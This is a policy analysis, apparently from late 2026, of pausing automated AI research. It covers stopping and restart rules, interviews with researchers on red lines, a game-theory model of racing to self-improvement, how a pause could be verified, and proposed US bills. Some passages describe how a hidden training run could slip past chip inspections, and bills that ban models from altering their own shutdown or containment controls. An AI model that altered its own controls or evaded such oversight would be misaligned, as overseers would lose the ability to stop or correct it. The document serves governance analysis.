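| What halts | Large training runs, experiments run by AI, and use of the newest model for research | Research continues and makes the next step larger |
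| Restart | The system passes named tests, run by people who did not build it | The halt ends when money or patience runs out |

Companies can easily get the third decision wrong. Suppose a company stops training large models for six months but lets its AI agents keep looking for better algorithms. If progress is running at double the old rate, algorithmic efficiency rises about fivefold in that time. The first model after the pause would then gain about 11 points on Epoch AI's index from better algorithms alone. The pause would give people six months to prepare, but it would also make the next capability gain larger.

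A halt can exempt customer service, monitoring and safety research. The exemption for safety research needs policing, because many safety experiments also improve capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant.

The restart condition determines whether a pause is temporary. If a halt ends on a fixed date, people can wait it out without fixing anything. But if nobody knows how to meet the restart condition, the pause is effectively a ban, and its supporters should say so.

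### Why the rule has to come first

Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. If AI research ran ten times as fast, five years of progress at the old pace would happen in the six months a government might take to agree on a rule. Some legal, institutional and physical safeguards take years to set up even when everyone agrees on them.

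Agreement is also easier to reach early because nobody yet knows who will be ahead. Once the acceleration has begun, the companies can see what the leader would lose from a pause and what its rivals would gain, so each would have a reason to prefer a trigger that stops the others first.

The drawback is that people have to write the rule when they know least about the system it will apply to. This was one of the main worries of the researchers interviewed in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026).

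### What researchers think of red lines

Of the 25 researchers in the study, mostly from leading AI companies and universities, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The 25 were split on red lines, which the study defines as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if a system crosses them.

Even supporters saw problems. One was that the more precisely a rule defines its threshold, the less that threshold is related to the danger. Anyone can check a benchmark score, but it is only loosely connected to an intelligence explosion. "Autonomous self-improvement" is much closer to what people fear, but much harder to measure. Another problem was enforcement. One researcher at a leading company expected verification to be "a nightmare", and some thought it would take authoritarian control or surveillance that nobody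 could justify. Several also worried that the line would be drawn too early, blocking useful work, or too late to be of any use.

Thresholds can go out of date quickly. One researcher suggested watching for AI that can complete 40-hour tasks as a milestone. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, and the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every four months. If that trend held, models passed 40 hours in the autumn, and METR would have needed new tasks to confirm it. A company that used this milestone as its trigger might have passed it without being able to tell when.

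A former employee of a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule will sometimes stop harmless work, but nobody can win an exception by arguing for one, which matters if the people asking are in a hurry or are relaying the arguments of a very persuasive AI.

Almost all the researchers favoured transparency, for example compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Five clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds, often without being asked. Outsiders can't enforce a trigger for stopping unless they can see whether a company has met it, although reporting alone won't make the company stop. Seventeen of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems to themselves.

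Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, and the sample was not random, so the numbers are a poor guide to opinion in the field. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR later found at Anthropic, though the reasons people gave have held up better than the numbers.

### Conditions for going ahead

Conitzer's working group, which met in October 2026 at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, started from the opposite question of when to go ahead. The group's leader wanted a list of specific, achievable conditions. One participant declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list.

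The rest spent two sessions filling a spreadsheet with conditions, assuming that several would probably have to hold at once. They listed concrete steps, such as repairing vulnerable software, as well as a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity.

These restart conditions differ mainly in whether anyone could tell that they had been met. An auditor can count unpatched vulnerabilities but can't certify a deep understanding of alignment, so a rule that required such understanding would also have to name the people whose judgement counts. Conitzer finds the easier conditions unsatisfying. He would want people first to have a coherent way of thinking about what might happen, which is sensible but has no obvious endpoint.

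### The case for proceeding

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence, takes the risks of self-improving AI very seriously but gives three reasons for building it in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. First, he argues that the benefits are likely to outweigh the risks, since superintelligence could cure diseases, create abundance and help protect the environment. Second, he thinks humanity will build self-improving AI whatever he does, so careful people should be among the builders. Third, he expects the same methods to make AI safer. He and his colleagues have worked on systems that automatically search AI models for surprising abilities and failures.

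The first reason is a good argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against a pause, which would only postpone the benefits. Postponing them would still do harm, since people would die in the meantime of diseases that AI might have cured. Whether the delay is justified depends on how much it lowers the risk, which Clune does not estimate.

The second reason is a clearer argument for working on safety than for starting another company. An extra competitor puts pressure on the others, and if everyone assumes the technology is inevitable, they help make it so. The third reason has the best evidence. In Anthropic's experiments, AI agents have already reduced known faults in small models, although people had found those faults first.

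### Calls for a slowdown, and doubts about the alarm

In June 2026, Anthropic said that slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and systems existed to verify it. Those systems do not exist yet, so the offer commits Anthropic to very little for now, but the company promised research and other work to help build them.

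In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development. The signatories ask for the ability to slow down but leave open whether anyone should use it.

The heads of the companies went further in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of them could in theory slow down at any time. But the companies' proposals depend on cooperation between them and to some extent on regulation, and competition, profit and opposition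 from President Trump are all obstacles.

Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, address governments. They ask for three things.

- Governments should get to see how far companies have automated their research. Companies would report standard figures on the pace of progress, on how they oversee their internal systems and on any incidents, and outside auditors might work inside the companies.
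- Governments should develop ways to constrain an explosion, such as limits on how much capability can rise within a given period and the option of pausing particular research workloads in data centres.
- Governments should prepare to adapt, with emergency plans and defences against misuse.

They do not ask for an immediate halt, and they warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except one it favours.

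Others think the alarm is exaggerated. Two of the researchers in the interview study clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and a larger group, mostly academics, saw little cause for concern. In sixteen of the interviews, researchers doubted explosive growth for technical reasons, such as shortages of computing power. One researcher expected change to be gradual and easy to observe. Each camp could attribute the other's view to incentives, since companies have investors to impress and academics work in a culture that rewards criticism. Conitzer accepts that scepticism about companies' claims is healthy, but wonders whether any company would advertise its product by describing the damage it could do.

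People who expect modest gains have less reason to oppose a conditional rule than an immediate ban. If they are right, a well-chosen trigger will rarely be met, and the rule will require little beyond reporting.

### When it pays to start first

Clune's second reason is that somebody will do it anyway. Conitzer tests this kind of argument with a game between two players, who could be companies or countries. Each player either starts recursive self-improvement or holds back. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1, but each process started does expected damage r to both players. One player's payoffs are as follows:

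| | The other starts | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| **Hold back** | −r | 0 |

Starting instead of holding back changes a player's payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other player does, so both start if r is below 1. When r is 1/4, each ends up with 1/2, which is better than the 0 they would get if neither started. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1, where both players start but would be better off if neither did. When r is 3/4, for example, each ends up with −1/2. If r is above 1, starting lowers the starter's own payoff, so a player who understands the risk holds back even if the other starts.

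Those results assume that two processes do twice the damage of one. Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which either every such process ends in disaster or none does, so a second one adds no risk. If r is then 3/2, a player who expects the other to start should start too, getting −1/2 instead of −3/2, because it faces the same danger either way and starting brings the benefit. A player who expects the other to hold back should also hold back. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. It is stable for both players to start or for both to hold back, but holding back is much better for everybody.

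He thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. The same reasoning can cover the cases in between if a second process adds only a fraction of the damage the first does.

| Damage from one process (r) | Second adds equal damage | Second adds half as much | Second adds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both start and gain | Both start and gain | Both start and gain |
| 0.75 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both start and gain |
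| 1.5 | Both hold back | Stag Hunt | Stag Hunt |
| 3 | Both hold back | Both hold back | Stag Hunt |

So if both players believe the risk is high, they no longer face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Either they hold back without any agreement, or each needs only enough confidence that the other will hold back too. In the last column, holding back is the better choice as long as the chance that the other starts is below 1 − 1/r. This limit is higher when the players think the technology is more dangerous, so they need less trust in each other. It is one in three when r is 1.5, two in three when r is 3, and 90% when r is 10.

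More players make this harder. With five rivals who decide independently and r at 1.5, holding back is worthwhile only if each rival has at most about an 8% chance of starting. Disagreement about the risk is a bigger problem. A player who thinks r is 0.25 starts regardless of what others do, and in a Stag Hunt, a second player who thinks r is 3 then does better to start too. Persuading the optimist with good evidence of danger could therefore change what both players do.

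In a true Prisoner's Dilemma, trust is not enough, because a player gains by starting even when it is certain that the other won't. With r at 3/4, the gain is 1/4 of the benefit of self-improvement. An agreement would need a penalty that cancels this gain, and if inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed half the benefit.

Conitzer compares the Stag Hunt to two tenants who both like candles, in a house that may be so flammable that one candle would burn it all down. Each might light candles because the other does. This habit would be strange unless they had started years ago with tiny candles that gave off little heat. He suspects AI companies are in a similar position, where each expects the others to keep pushing ahead because they always have.

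The model's players choose only once, while a real company drifts towards full automation in stages. The players also suffer equally from a disaster and gain nothing from preventing each other's success. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes President Trump describing a different game: "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A government that believes this will put a high value on starting and may put a low value on r.

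### Checking that others have stopped

A large training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre for weeks or months, along with the electricity to power and cool them. Inspectors can count the chips and read the electricity meters, but they cannot tell from outside what the chips are being used for, since the same chips can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. To find out, they need the operator's job records and some way of knowing that the records are complete.

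Anthropic considers verifying a pause in AI development much harder than verifying older arms control agreements. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, their inputs have many ordinary uses, and a developer who secretly continues while others pause could take the lead. Countries have built verification systems for other complex technologies, such as the missiles covered by the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, but developing the infrastructure and trust took decades.

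Software progress is harder to see than hardware progress. New hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can put a better algorithm to work almost at once. An algorithm takes up no space, and researchers can develop it through experiments on small models that look like ordinary work. Most of the evidence stays inside the company, which uses its new systems internally first.

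Better software also undermines hardware inspections. Suppose a forbidden training run needs a tenth of a company's chips for three months, and inspectors can account for 99% of the chips. The run would take two and a half years on the remaining 1%. If researchers made training ten times as efficient, the hidden run would again take three months. That improvement takes about two years if efficiency triples annually, but only about eight months if overall progress is running at double the old rate. A pause that covers training but not research therefore gets harder to verify as research continues.

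Inspectors who work inside a company, as METR's staff did at Anthropic, could see more of this. Chan and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model. But inspectors can work only in countries that let them in, so an international pause would still depend on a treaty. The same article warns that without a treaty, a country that fears a rival's sudden lead might threaten or take pre-emptive action.

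Verification can be useful without being perfect. In the Stag Hunt with r = 3, a player can hold back even if it thinks the other is slightly more likely to cheat than not. Demanding near-certain verification makes most sense to people who think the risk is low.

### What a pause by one company achieves

A company can stop on its own immediately, without a treaty or inspectors. Anthropic argues that this accomplishes much less than a coordinated stop, because it changes who leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. This argument is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company that would rather not stop alone.

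How much one company achieves by pausing alone depends on whether risks add up. If each self-improvement process is a separate danger, the company removes its own share of the risk, which could be most of the total if its systems are far ahead. If a single process is enough for disaster and a rival is about to start one, the pause delays the danger only until the rival catches up. A company with a three-month lead can still spend three months on testing without falling behind. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 showed that a leading developer can stop part of its work at short notice.

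When one company pauses alone, others also learn that a well-informed competitor thinks the danger is serious enough to justify what it gives up by pausing. A pause is more convincing than a signature on a statement. Other companies will learn more if the company publishes what triggered it.

### Laws, bills and agreements as of December 2026

Chan and colleagues reviewed reporting rules, including California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. They found that current rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not say which indicators companies must report. A regulator may therefore learn of an acceleration only if the company chooses to disclose it.

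Two proposals in the US Congress deal with self-improvement directly. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the Human Control Over AI Act, which Representative Ro Khanna was planning in September to introduce. It would ban recursive self-improvement and prohibit models from altering their main goals, containment or shutdown controls "on their own". Both bans would end once federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had given its approval. The agency would license training and deployment, and independent auditors inside every leading laboratory would report to it. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or kill switches would face criminal penalties.

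This comes closer to a full stopping rule than most company policies because it names who decides and what allows a restart. Its weak point may be the phrase "on their own" in the published summary. People at the leading companies still direct the research and approve its results, so a company could argue that its models do not improve themselves on their own even if AI does nearly all the work.

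Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a broader bill the same month. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issued safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, that several employees of AI companies supported the bill, and that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

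The Sanders–Casar bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence, which, according to Roll Call, include the ability to modify their own functions. Read literally, the ban could cover a coding agent that edits its own tools, whatever the size of the resulting gain. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for a more measured approach.

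Both bills would have the United States seek international agreements, but the president told the United Nations that he opposes a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He has still made some arrangements with China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would begin a dialogue on superintelligence by November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) adds that they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the US government said both believed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

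These commitments concern incidents and the use of weapons, and do not limit how far or how fast either country automates AI research. The incident channel could still be useful to a laboratory automating that research, which would need a quick way to warn people abroad if it lost control of a successor. The warning would be more credible if the two governments had already used the channel for smaller failures.
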